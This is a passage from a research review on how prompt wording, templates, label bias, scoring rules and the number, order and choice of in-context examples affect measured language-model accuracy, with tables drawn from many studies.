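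On MATH, the researchers always used four examples, and every model remained sensitive to some degree. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which was robust on CommonsenseQA with no examples, was the most sensitive of the eight models on MATH. Zhuo and colleagues link sensitivity to confidence, reporting that the more probability a model gave the right answer, the less its correctness depended on the prompt. If so, examples should help most where they raise the probability the model gives the right answer, and four examples may not do that for a hard competition problem.

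### Whether the choice of instruction still matters

*InstructEval* (Ajith, Pan and colleagues, 2023) bears on whether someone who already has a few labelled examples should spend time on the instruction. It compared seven approaches to the instruction on nine tasks, using 13 models of 1.1 to 20 billion parameters. The approaches were no instruction, a generic line such as "Solve the following task:", instructions from a curated public collection, paraphrases by ChatGPT, and three automatic methods that search for a good instruction. The study tested each with no demonstrations and with six, keeping the layout of the examples fixed.

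They scored each method by its relative gain, the percentage by which its accuracy exceeds the average of all the methods on the same model and task. If the average is 50% and a method reaches 55%, its gain is 10. The table gives the gap between the best and worst methods, after averaging over models and tasks:

| Model size | Task type | No demonstrations | Six demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
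| Under 6 billion | classification | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Under 6 billion | multiple choice | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Under 6 billion | open questions | 40.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 billion and over | classification | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| 6 billion and over | multiple choice | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 billion and over | open questions | 25.9 | 1.1 |

Part of this decline occurs because demonstrations usually raise average accuracy, which makes the same difference a smaller percentage of it. But this effect alone could explain the drop from 25.9 to 1.1 on open questions only if accuracy had risen more than twentyfold. With six demonstrations, the method of choosing an instruction made almost no difference on most tasks.

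Small models on classification tasks are the exception, and two data sets stand out. On AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, the gap over all 13 models was 21.4 without demonstrations and 20.6 with six. One automatic method did far worse than the rest in both settings. Its sample instruction wrongly lists "U.S." as one of the categories. Another automatic method produced the string "Tools undergradCam firmwareCam" for the same task, yet came very close to the best result with six demonstrations. The examples seem to have been able to make up for a meaningless instruction, but not for one with wrong information. Even without the worst method, the gap did not shrink, going from 6.4 with no demonstrations to 7.1 with six.

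The other data set tests models on emotions in tweets, and there the gap grew from 10.4 to 12.7. With six demonstrations, leaving out the instruction worked best, while the curated instructions and the ChatGPT paraphrases did worse than average. Leaving it out also worked best on three other tasks, so it came first more often than any other method. Ajith and colleagues suggest that dropping the instruction may be best when demonstrations are available. It would be unwise to apply that advice to current models, which have had far more training in following instructions.

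These results probably understate how much the wording matters for any one model. Each figure averages over five runs per method and over several models, so an instruction that helps one model and hurts another can look neutral.

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, and instruction-tuned versions called Alpaca, on ANLI, where the model judges whether one statement follows from another. They varied ten features of the set-up, including the number of examples (two or five) and the quality of the instructions (good or bad), and ran each of the 1,536 resulting configurations on the same 600 items. They used a regression to estimate the average effect of each feature on accuracy, and an analysis of variance to look for interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on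 another.

The quality of the instruction had the largest effect at every model size. Going from two to five examples had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant, and the number of examples had few or no interactions with the other features. If three more examples had made the instruction much less important, the analysis should have found an interaction between the two. It could have missed a weaker interaction, because testing so many combinations required a very strict significance threshold.

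The size of the instruction effect depends partly on the experiment's design. The researchers first tried 15 instructions, then used the two best and the two worst to represent good and bad quality. Comparing extremes will nearly always show a larger effect than comparing prompts with two and five examples.

Both studies include ANLI and the smaller LLaMA models, yet their results differ sharply. In Ajith and colleagues' results, the gap between methods on ANLI was only about 0.5% of average accuracy with six demonstrations. But they placed the instruction once, at the top of the prompt, and kept the same field names and label words throughout. In Weber and colleagues' experiment, the instruction wrapped around each item, and changing it could also change the label words. What Weber and colleagues call the "instruction" therefore includes much of what other studies call the template.

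They also found that accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly when the demonstrations carried randomly chosen instructions instead of the one used for the query. The wording right around the query mattered most, and adding demonstrations does not change that wording.

### Task descriptions and examples as partial substitutes

If examples and instructions give the model some of the same information, a better instruction should also make the examples less important. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* tested this by corrupting the labels in the demonstrations. For each of 17 classification data sets, the researchers fitted a line, y = β₀ + β₁s, where y is accuracy and s is the share of demonstrations with correct labels. The slope β₁ measures how much the model depends on those labels. Averaged over the data sets, it reached 0.309 in one setting, so making every label wrong would lower accuracy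 by about 31 points.

They also compared correct labels with random ones. Their second measure is the accuracy lost by switching to random labels, as a fraction of the accuracy gained by adding correctly labelled demonstrations. Suppose accuracy is 50% without demonstrations, 80% with correct labels and 65% with random labels. The ratio is 15/30, so half the benefit of the demonstrations depends on having the right labels.

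With GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two open models of 6 and 20 billion parameters, both measures fell as the task description became more detailed, and accuracy did not get worse. This is probably because the description already gave the model some of the information it would otherwise have had to infer from the labels. InstructEval found that demonstrations, in turn, made the instruction less important on most tasks.

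A task description can only partly substitute for examples. It can explain what counts as hate speech, but examples also show the layout, the label words and how often each label occurs. Depending less on the examples' labels isn't always good either, because a model that relies on a description that is slightly wrong for the data will learn less from examples that would have corrected it.

### How far this conflicts with the template experiments

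Sclar and colleagues found no decline in template sensitivity between one and five examples, perhaps because the first example had already produced most of the reduction. The POSIX table supports this explanation, since the first example cut template sensitivity by more than half in three of the four models. Weber and colleagues, who began with two examples, also found little further change.

The type of rewording also affects how much sensitivity remains. With three examples, changing the template still moved the index about 4 to 14 times as much as rewording the question. With the same number of examples, a study that changes templates can therefore find a serious problem while one that paraphrases questions finds almost none.

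Instruction tuning may account for some of the rest. In the POSIX table, adding the second and third examples lowered template sensitivity by a total of 30% and 21% in the two tuned models, but raised it slightly in the two base models. This would fit with the results for Zhuo and colleagues' chat models, which kept improving, and for the base Llama 2 models that Sclar and colleagues used, which did not. But four models are too few to establish this, especially since the scores vary widely from question to question.

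The content of the tuning data also seems to matter. Chatterjee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on FLAN, a collection with many multiple-choice questions in varied templates. With no examples in the prompt, the model's sensitivity score on MMLU fell from 1.12 to 0.23 for template changes but stayed at 0.16 for reworded questions.

Studies also disagree about whether tuned models are generally less sensitive to prompt wording, possibly because they use different measures. On Alpaca's open-ended requests, Llama-2-7B-chat was more sensitive to paraphrases than its base model, with POSIX scores of 0.66 and 0.25. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, by contrast, reports lower sensitivity in almost all tuned models. A tuned model often puts most of its probability on one phrasing of an answer, so any other phrasing gets a tiny probability, which produces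 a large ratio in POSIX. The interaction measure first rescales the contributions of the words and phrases, which should remove much of that effect.

### Newer models and longer prompts

The same 2026 study comes closest to varying both the instruction's wording and the number of examples on recent models. The researchers repeated their template experiments with paraphrased and reordered instructions, again using at most three examples. They used Dolly-15k, a collection of mostly open-ended requests, and found that examples reduced sensitivity there too.

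No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine natural paraphrases of an instruction with more than a handful of examples. Studies with longer prompts keep the wording fixed or vary something else. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) added 100, 200 or 300 examples to the same base prompt for each task. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* also used a single instruction. The addition experiments in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* and the closely related *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* go up to 50 examples, but they vary the prompt by using a wrong symbol, which is a misleading cue and a poor substitute for a paraphrase.

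Larger models may also be less sensitive to wording before any examples are added, which leaves less sensitivity for examples to reduce. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with ten paraphrases of an instruction for ranking search results. Before task-specific training, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored between 0.20 and 0.48 depending on the paraphrase, on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. The study's sensitivity score fell from 0.091 for that model to 0.033 at 4 billion parameters and 0.013 at 8 billion. An experiment with hundreds of examples would therefore need a task where wording clearly affects performance before the examples are added.

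## Label bias and scoring rules as sources of measured sensitivity

Scoring a model requires a rule for turning its output into an answer. One common rule picks the allowed label to which the model gives the highest probability. Another searches the generated text for a label. Either rule can extract the wrong answer under some templates and not others, so accuracy may vary even if the model's ability to do the task stays the same. If this causes most of the sensitivity, demonstrations might reduce it mainly by showing the model how to answer.

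### Three biases in the label probabilities

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) proposed an early version of this explanation in *Calibrate Before Use*. They tested GPT-3 with different random sets of examples and found that accuracy depended heavily on the set. On three data sets, the variation was still high with 16 examples, the most they tried. Adding the first example sometimes lowered accuracy. On DBPedia, a data set of encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 topics, the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

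"Calibrate Before Use" traces the variation in GPT-3's accuracy across prompts to three biases. Majority label bias favours labels that appear often in the prompt. With a single example, the model often just repeated that example's label, which explains the drop in accuracy on DBPedia. Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt and can override the majority. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. Common token bias favours words that are frequent in the training data. DBPedia has equal numbers of books and artists, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

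The usual result was a simple shift in the probabilities. With one prompt for film reviews, the model gave "positive" a high probability even for many negative reviews. Raising the cut-off for calling a review positive from 0.5 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy, so the probabilities did separate most positive reviews from negative ones. A new template can shift the probabilities by a different amount, and a fixed cut-off of 0.5 then produces different errors.

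### Correcting the bias with an empty question

To estimate the bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the query with a content-free input such as "N/A" and recorded the label probabilities. An unbiased model should favour no label here. They then corrected the probabilities for real queries:

```
q = softmax(W p + b),   with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0
```

Here p lists the label probabilities for the query, and p_cf lists those for the content-free input, "N/A". Multiplying by W divides each label's probability for the query by its probability for "N/A". The softmax turns the results back into probabilities without changing which label ranks highest.

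With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive and a 38.2% chance of being negative. Suppose a lukewarm review gets 58% positive and 42% negative. Without calibration, the answer is "positive". Calibration divides each probability by the one for "N/A", which gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the answer changes to "negative". With two labels, this is the same as moving the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

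Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. Its effect on the variation was less even. Averaging the published results over six classification data sets gives these standard deviations, in accuracy points, across five random sets of examples:

| GPT-3 version | Calibrated | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | no | 7.2 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| 2.7 billion | yes | 5.9 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
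| 175 billion | no | 4.6 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | yes | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

For the large model, calibration removed about 60% of the variation with four examples and about a third with one or eight. It helped the small model less, and did not help it at all with eight examples. Five sets are too few for precise estimates, but shifted label probabilities seem to explain a substantial part of the large model's variation and much less of the small model's.

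The table shows the effect of choosing different examples with the template fixed. Zhao and colleagues separately kept the examples fixed and tried 15 templates for film reviews. Calibration raised average accuracy and made it vary less. Voronov and colleagues later found that calibrated predictions were more sensitive to the template than channel predictions, so calibration does not remove template sensitivity in general.

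### Why more examples can shift a bias without removing it

Adding examples may not weaken recency bias, the tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt, because some example always comes last. Adding a positive review after a negative one can shift the bias from negative to positive without making it smaller. Common token bias is a tendency, learned in training, to predict frequent words. Examples can only counteract it, for instance by showing that rare labels are possible.

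It is less clear whether majority label bias fades as demonstrations are added, because that depends on whether the model responds more to the share of examples with each label or to the number by which one label outnumbers the other. If two labels are equally common and examples are drawn at random, the standard deviation of the share of positive examples falls from 25 percentage points with four examples to 12.5 with sixteen. But the typical surplus of one label over the other doubles from 2 examples to 4.

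In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) measured label bias in Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models on 279 tasks, with zero to 16 demonstrations. One of their measures computes accuracy separately for each correct label, then divides the standard deviation of those accuracies by overall accuracy. If a model gets 84% of positive reviews right but only 36% of negative ones, and the two are equally common, the score is 24/60 = 0.4.

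For Llama 2, this score was at least 0.6 with zero or two examples, and around 0.9 in the base models. It fell to about 0.4 with eight examples, and 16 examples brought little or no further improvement. So examples reduced label bias considerably, but a substantial bias remained. Reif and Schwartz used only one template per task, so these scores don't show how much the bias differs between templates.

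They also found that unequal numbers of each label mattered less than the GPT-3 results suggest. With eight examples and two labels, the imbalance had little effect unless at least seven examples shared a label. Which examples were used mattered a lot, however, and sets that gave worse performance also tended to give stronger bias. The correlation between performance and bias was −0.74, though part of that comes from dividing by accuracy.

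On these newer models, Zhao and colleagues' correction brought little or no gain in accuracy, and it made the bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) points out that a task's typical vocabulary can itself favour a label, which "N/A" can't detect, and proposes replacing "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. Reif and Schwartz found that this helped when there were few examples, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models with eight or more.

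They had better results using the examples themselves. Their method removes one example from the prompt, asks the model to label it, and repeats this for each of the others. The average probabilities then replace those for "N/A". With eight or 16 examples, this reduced bias more than either earlier method, although some remained. The method also gets more reliable as N grows, because there are more examples to estimate the bias from.

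### Letting another model mark the answers

*Flaw or Artifact?* goes further and argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. The researchers tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 12 templates on each of six benchmarks, three multiple-choice and three free-answer. The multiple-choice templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the naming of the options and the requested form of the answer.

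They first scored the open models' multiple-choice answers by comparing the probabilities of the options. Then they had Gemini 2.0 Flash read each model's written answer and decide whether it matched the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% under the first method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The study also reports a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible for 12 templates with so small a deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

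The templates may explain why the first method did so badly. One template instructs the model to begin its answer with "I have chosen option". A model that obeys will write "I" first, so the probabilities of the option letters at that point are weak evidence of which option it would choose. A person reading the full answer could easily see which option the model chose.

Free-form answers can also lose marks because of their wording. The usual score for NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". On MATH, by contrast, the existing rule converts equivalent expressions to the same form, and replacing it with a judge made little difference. A well-designed rule can therefore score answers as well as a judge when their format is regular enough.

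The judge also made rankings more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that both templates put the models in the same order:

| Benchmark | Original scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Both columns use the same models in each row. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the four open models still often changed rank between templates when the judge scored the answers. The correlation rises to 0.90 when the three proprietary models are included, probably partly because they are clearly stronger and rank highest under every template.

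The researchers also rescored Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is related to the models used in many of the earlier template experiments. Its standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the improvement isn't limited to newer models. It is therefore risky to treat a large spread under likelihood scoring as evidence that a model failed to understand the task.

### Can the judge be trusted?

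A judge that is too lenient could mask sensitivity, because measured sensitivity would be zero if it accepted every answer. To check this, three people marked 600 answers from each benchmark. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with an overall kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Agreement was lower on NarrativeQA, at 0.67. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave similar results for most models.

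Judging models are also sensitive to their prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent wordings of a judging prompt on ten questions. GPT-4o-mini chose the same response under both wordings on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. The sample is very small, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than comparing an answer with a reference. Still, results from a judge should ideally be checked with a second judging prompt as well as a second judge.

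### Sensitivity that better scoring leaves behind

The human check in *Flaw or Artifact?* also contains the best reason not to dismiss sensitivity altogether. All 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73% of the questions, which the researchers present as a high rate. On the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, and on GPQA Diamond that share was 48%. These differences between templates mostly cancel out in the average accuracy.

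*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with free-form answers to reworded questions. The study tested 13 models on four benchmarks of facts and mathematics, and filtered the paraphrases to make sure the meaning stayed the same. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but on up to 23% of questions, the verdict for the original wording differed from the most common verdict across all wordings.

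That 23% overstates how often answers changed between right and wrong, because the factual benchmarks had a third verdict, "not attempted". On one of them, SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's verdict changed on 21.8% of questions, although the model was right on only 9.1% in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote. At least a quarter of those changes must therefore have been between a wrong answer and no attempt.

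More recent models still show some sensitivity. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to questions, such as typos, extra characters and paraphrases. With no examples in the prompt, the worst paraphrase lowered scores across six multiple-choice benchmarks by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. They asked for the answer as a letter, so part of these losses could come from scoring. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that the stronger of its four models performed well despite changes that preserved the meaning, which is closer to the view in *Flaw or Artifact?*.

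Some effects of the prompt clearly begin before any scoring. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) put a false claim about the answer before each question and changed only the word introducing it. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 95.6% of the time after "Instruction:" and 11.4% after "Example:". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changing the word also reversed which answer was more probable before the model wrote anything. However, calling a claim an example arguably changes what the reader should do with it, so this isn't a clean case of prompt sensitivity.

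### What this predicts as examples accumulate

If examples mainly teach the form of the answer, sensitivity caused by failed matching should drop with the first example and then level off. Suppose a model knows the answer to 80% of questions, and a program can read its answers 95% of the time under template A and 65% under template B. If reading failures are equally common for right and wrong answers, measured accuracy is 76% and 52%, a spread of 24 points. If one example raises the reading rates to 99% and 97%, the spread falls to 1.6 points, and later examples can reduce it only slightly.

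There is good evidence that examples do teach the form. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, compared the same questions with no examples and with five, using four instruction-tuned models and nine classification data sets. They divided the gain in accuracy into three parts:

- Label space: the model stops giving answers outside the allowed set, such as "neutral" when the options are positive and negative.
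- Label format: the model expresses an allowed answer in a form that the program recognises.
- Discrimination: the model replaces a wrong but readable answer with the right one.

A large part of the gain came from the first two. Discrimination was unstable, and on every data set it was negative for at least one model. Putting wrong labels in the examples reduced discrimination but had little effect on how many answers became readable. This helps explain why *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that random labels reduced accuracy only slightly, while the set of labels and the overall format mattered a good deal.

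The reported curves only partly fit the prediction. Chatterjee and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues both found that sensitivity dropped most when the first example was added. But POSIX doesn't check answers against a key, so failed matching can't explain the drop in POSIX.

The results from Sclar and colleagues fit less well. Their models' accuracy was as strongly correlated with producing a valid answer with five examples as with one, so a single example hadn't settled the format. They also measured the spread by comparing label probabilities, which always yields a valid label, so invalid answers couldn't have caused it. Label bias could have, but Reif and Schwartz found that bias in smaller Llama 2 models fell between two and eight examples on tasks from the same collection. If bias were the main cause, the spread should probably have narrowed somewhat between one and five examples, and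 it didn't. In *Brittlebench*, stray characters around the prompt were especially damaging when the prompt contained examples, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that examples ensure a valid answer format.

No published experiment appears to test the prediction directly by keeping the templates fixed, adding examples step by step and having a judge mark the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* used examples only on MATH, and changed them along with the template. The idea that failed matching causes a drop in sensitivity at the first example is therefore an inference. Researchers could check it by starting with a prompt that produces readable answers without examples. When Long and colleagues listed the allowed labels in the instruction, all of ChatGPT's answers were readable without examples, and adding examples then barely improved accuracy. If sensitivity still fell sharply at the first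 example in that setting, failed matching could not be the reason.

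## Long prompts: order and choice of examples from dozens to thousands

Experiments with dozens to thousands of demonstrations mostly vary their order or choice and keep the template and instruction fixed, so they provide only indirect evidence about layout and wording. They test whether the choice and order of examples stop mattering once there are enough of them. For classification this is largely true, as long as the order is random. For mathematics problems with worked solutions, one study reports the opposite, based on much less evidence.

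### Order effects in short prompts

Reordering even a handful of examples can change a model's results, partly because the model processes each example using only the ones before it. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022), Lu and colleagues tested four examples in all 24 possible orders. Accuracy varied with the order, and an order that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another, as the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) recounts.

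Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, tested prompts of up to 20 examples on eight models of at most 13 billion parameters and eight data sets. For each combination of model and data set, they drew five sets of 20 examples, put each set in 20 random orders, and measured accuracy after every added example. Averaged over the orders, accuracy rose for roughly the first eight examples and then levelled off. In individual orders, it kept fluctuating up to 20 examples, so a smooth average curve can hide unstable prompts.

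In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering examples with the effect of choosing different ones. They tested 14 open models and GPT-5 nano with 8 to 28 examples. For each data set, they drew ten sets of examples and put each set in the same ten orders, defined as rearrangements of its alphabetical order. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 points across orders of the same examples and 2.25 points across different examples in the same order. They conclude that the order of examples can matter about as much as which examples are chosen.

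That conclusion needs care. The 100 accuracies form a grid, with a row for each set of examples and a column for each order. The order figure is the average deviation within rows, and the selection figure is the average within columns. If every prompt got an arbitrary accuracy, with no set and no order better than the others overall, the two figures would be equal. We would therefore expect similar figures if the effect of an order depends mostly on which examples are in it.

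Finding a good order can still raise scores. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 32.6% on DBPedia over 128 orders, and got 63.7% with the order that did best on a separate development set. Most gains were far smaller, often 2 to 5 points. The search worked about as well with 250 labelled development examples as with 1,000, but someone who has 250 labelled examples could also put them all in the prompt.

### Classification with up to 2,000 examples

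*AdapShot* (2026) credits Agarwal and colleagues' *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) with the first systematic study of long prompts, which found large gains from hundreds of examples. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues' *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) examined how stable such prompts are. It used five classification tasks with 6 to 151 labels, such as sorting questions by type (TREC) or digital-assistant requests by purpose (Clinic-150), and one chat summarisation task. The main models were three versions of Llama-2-7B, with context windows of about 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, along with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Prompts for these models had up to 2,000 demonstrations.

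One study measured order sensitivity by shuffling the demonstrations and counting how many predictions changed, averaged over three shuffles. On every classification task, less than half as many predictions changed with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10. Outputs that match no label can't explain this decline, because the models could output only valid labels.

Higher accuracy might explain the drop in changed predictions, though. In the 80,000-token Llama 2, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average. Its best scores on the five tasks average about 86%, so its error rate must have fallen from at least 50% to around 15%, a drop of about 70%. If changed predictions fell by only a little more than half, they fell proportionally less than errors did. The result therefore doesn't show that the model is less sensitive to order on the items that are still difficult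 for it.

Bertsch and colleagues also tried a deliberately bad order, with all the examples of each label grouped together. This made little difference in short prompts, but with 1,169 examples from Clinic-150 it lowered the accuracy of the Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token context window by 25.7 points.

This is consistent with the shuffling result, because random shuffles of a long list almost never group the examples by label. With two labels, the share of orders that are fully grouped falls from a third with two examples of each label to about one in 92,000 with ten of each. As prompts get longer, random orders become more alike in how well they mix the labels, while the worst orders become more harmful. Pasting in a spreadsheet sorted by category is an easy way to produce one of the worst orders by accident.

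Newer models can also be very sensitive to extreme orders. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models 2,000 labelled items and asked for the most common label. It tested several order patterns and four versions of the instruction, including one that reminded the model to use every item. With every version, accuracy differed by 43 to 74 points between order patterns in the three models tested, which included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The items weren't demonstrations of a task, so the size of the gap may not carry over to in-context learning. But the results show that rewording the instruction doesn't always fix sensitivity to order.

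### Why more examples help with classification

With a longer prompt, the model might learn the task better by combining all the demonstrations, or the prompt might just be more likely to contain one relevant to the query. To distinguish these explanations, Bertsch and colleagues restricted the model's attention, the mechanism through which each part of a text draws on earlier parts. Normally, each demonstration can draw on all the earlier ones. The researchers divided the prompt into blocks and let each demonstration draw only on nearby blocks and the first block, while the query could still draw on the whole prompt.

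With 500 demonstrations from Banking77, accuracy was 80.0% under normal attention. It was 77.5% when each demonstration could attend to its own block of 50, the two blocks before it and the first block, but fell to 18.7% when each could attend only to its own block. Demonstrations therefore need some context from one another, but processing each one together with hundreds of others adds little. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from retrieval, in which the query attends to the relevant demonstrations.

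Retrieval would explain why random shuffling matters little in long prompts, since the model can usually find a relevant example wherever it appears. It would also be consistent with the harm from grouping examples by label. If the model processes each example mainly in the context of its neighbours, and those neighbours all have the same label, it gets little help in distinguishing between labels.

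The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on Clinic-150 with 50 to 3,000 examples, this time without restricting the output. Accuracy levelled off early, but the number of invalid labels kept falling. One example can't show all 151 possible labels, so it can take many examples to remove invalid labels as a source of measured sensitivity.

### Choosing the examples

The choice of examples also matters less in long classification prompts. On Banking77, Bertsch and colleagues compared random examples with examples that shared words with the query. The advantage of the matched examples fell from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500. Some of this drop is inevitable, because a random draw of 1,500 from a pool of about 10,000 will include many examples that resemble the query.

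Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, tested selection more broadly. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 data sets covering translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. With 64 examples, they compared random selection with four other methods, three of which favoured similar, varied or difficult examples, while the fourth arranged examples from easy to hard. The other methods did significantly better than random selection in only 18 of 216 comparisons, and chance alone would produce between 5 and 11 such results.

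Selection still sometimes helped on classification, which accounted for 13 of those 18 gains but only 60 of the comparisons. The low number of gains on the reasoning tasks is less informative than it looks, because the pools held only about 100 to 150 examples. Two methods that each picked 64 would share about half of them by chance.

Baek and colleagues explain the fading effect by coverage. They represented each example as a point in space, with similar examples close together, and measured the volume that the chosen points enclosed. On almost every data set, 64 examples already covered more than 80% of the volume of the full set, regardless of the selection method. They also found that performance generally began to fall once the prompt used more than a quarter of the context window, in tests where they repeated examples to fill it.

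They also tried three orders: random, most similar examples first, and most similar examples last. Average scores differed by less than a point on all four types of task, so a large, consistent benefit from placing similar examples near the query is unlikely. But similar averages don't show that two random orders give the same answers. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, shuffling 12 demonstrations left the model's average margin unchanged, yet examples that matched the query had a stronger effect when the last of them was close to it.

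Later work has sometimes overstated these results. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested selection methods with up to 200 examples and found that the benefit of choosing similar ones levelled off. They did not test order, on the grounds that Bertsch and colleagues had shown it has a negligible effect in long prompts. But Bertsch and colleagues reported that some sensitivity to order remained. They also did not test maths problems, which make up one of the four main data sets in the newer study.

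### Mathematics with worked solutions

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested whether order also stops mattering on reasoning tasks, using maths problems and questions about detective novels. Their demonstrations were chain-of-thought, meaning they included the reasoning steps between the question and the answer. This makes them long (one in geometry takes up about 30 times as much text as one from Banking77), so the prompts had at most 128 demonstrations.

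Adding demonstrations steadily improved models that reason at length before answering, such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, but ordinary models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 gave unstable results and often got worse. The choice of examples also mattered. Picking the questions most similar to the query helped on Banking77, but on geometry, number theory and the detective stories it did worse than picking the least similar questions or using an unselected set. Two problems about right triangles, for example, can look alike but need different methods.

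Chung and colleagues measured order sensitivity as the standard deviation of accuracy across five random orders of the same demonstrations. It was low on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks it rose with the number of demonstrations, both in Qwen2.5-14B and in the reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

This seems to conflict with the results of Baek and colleagues, who found no effect of order on their four reasoning data sets, but their order test compared averages and their prompts asked for the answer alone. Order may matter here because of the worked solutions rather than the difficulty of the task. An experiment could check this by giving the same maths problems with and without worked solutions, in many orders.

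Chung and colleagues repeated their measurement with a new set of demonstrations. They compared the solutions that came with the data set with solutions that the model had written itself. In the geometry rows, the self-written solutions all had wrong final answers. The table gives the standard deviation over five orders, in accuracy points:

| Model and task | Solutions from | 16 | 32 | 64 | Most* |
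|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | data set | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | model | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | data set | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | model | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | data set | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | model | 1.19 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
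| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | data set | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | model | 0.72 | 1.13 | 1.62 | 1.16 |

*128 demonstrations for number theory and 90 for geometry.

They describe these results as showing the same trends, but the support is uneven. With solutions from the data set, the deviation ended higher than it began in three models and slightly lower in Qwen3-14B. With solutions the models wrote themselves, it ended lower in three of the four. If order sensitivity grows with the number of demonstrations, it may do so mainly when the solutions are written in a style unlike the model's own.

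### Whether five orders are enough

Five orders give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If accuracies follow a bell curve, a measured deviation of 1 point is compatible with a true value from 0.6 to 2.9 points. Two such estimates differ significantly at the 5% level only if one is at least about 3.1 times the other. In none of the eight rows does the standard deviation change by that much between the shortest and the longest prompts. Detecting a true doubling four times out of five would take nearly 20 orders at each length.

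Random text generation also adds variation. Chung and colleagues used each developer's recommended settings, which include random sampling for Qwen3's reasoning mode. The number theory test has 540 problems, so the score of a model with 90% accuracy could vary by up to 1.3 points between runs even if the order stayed the same. Nearly all the Qwen3 figures in the table are below that. Running each order several times would show how much of the variation comes from the order.

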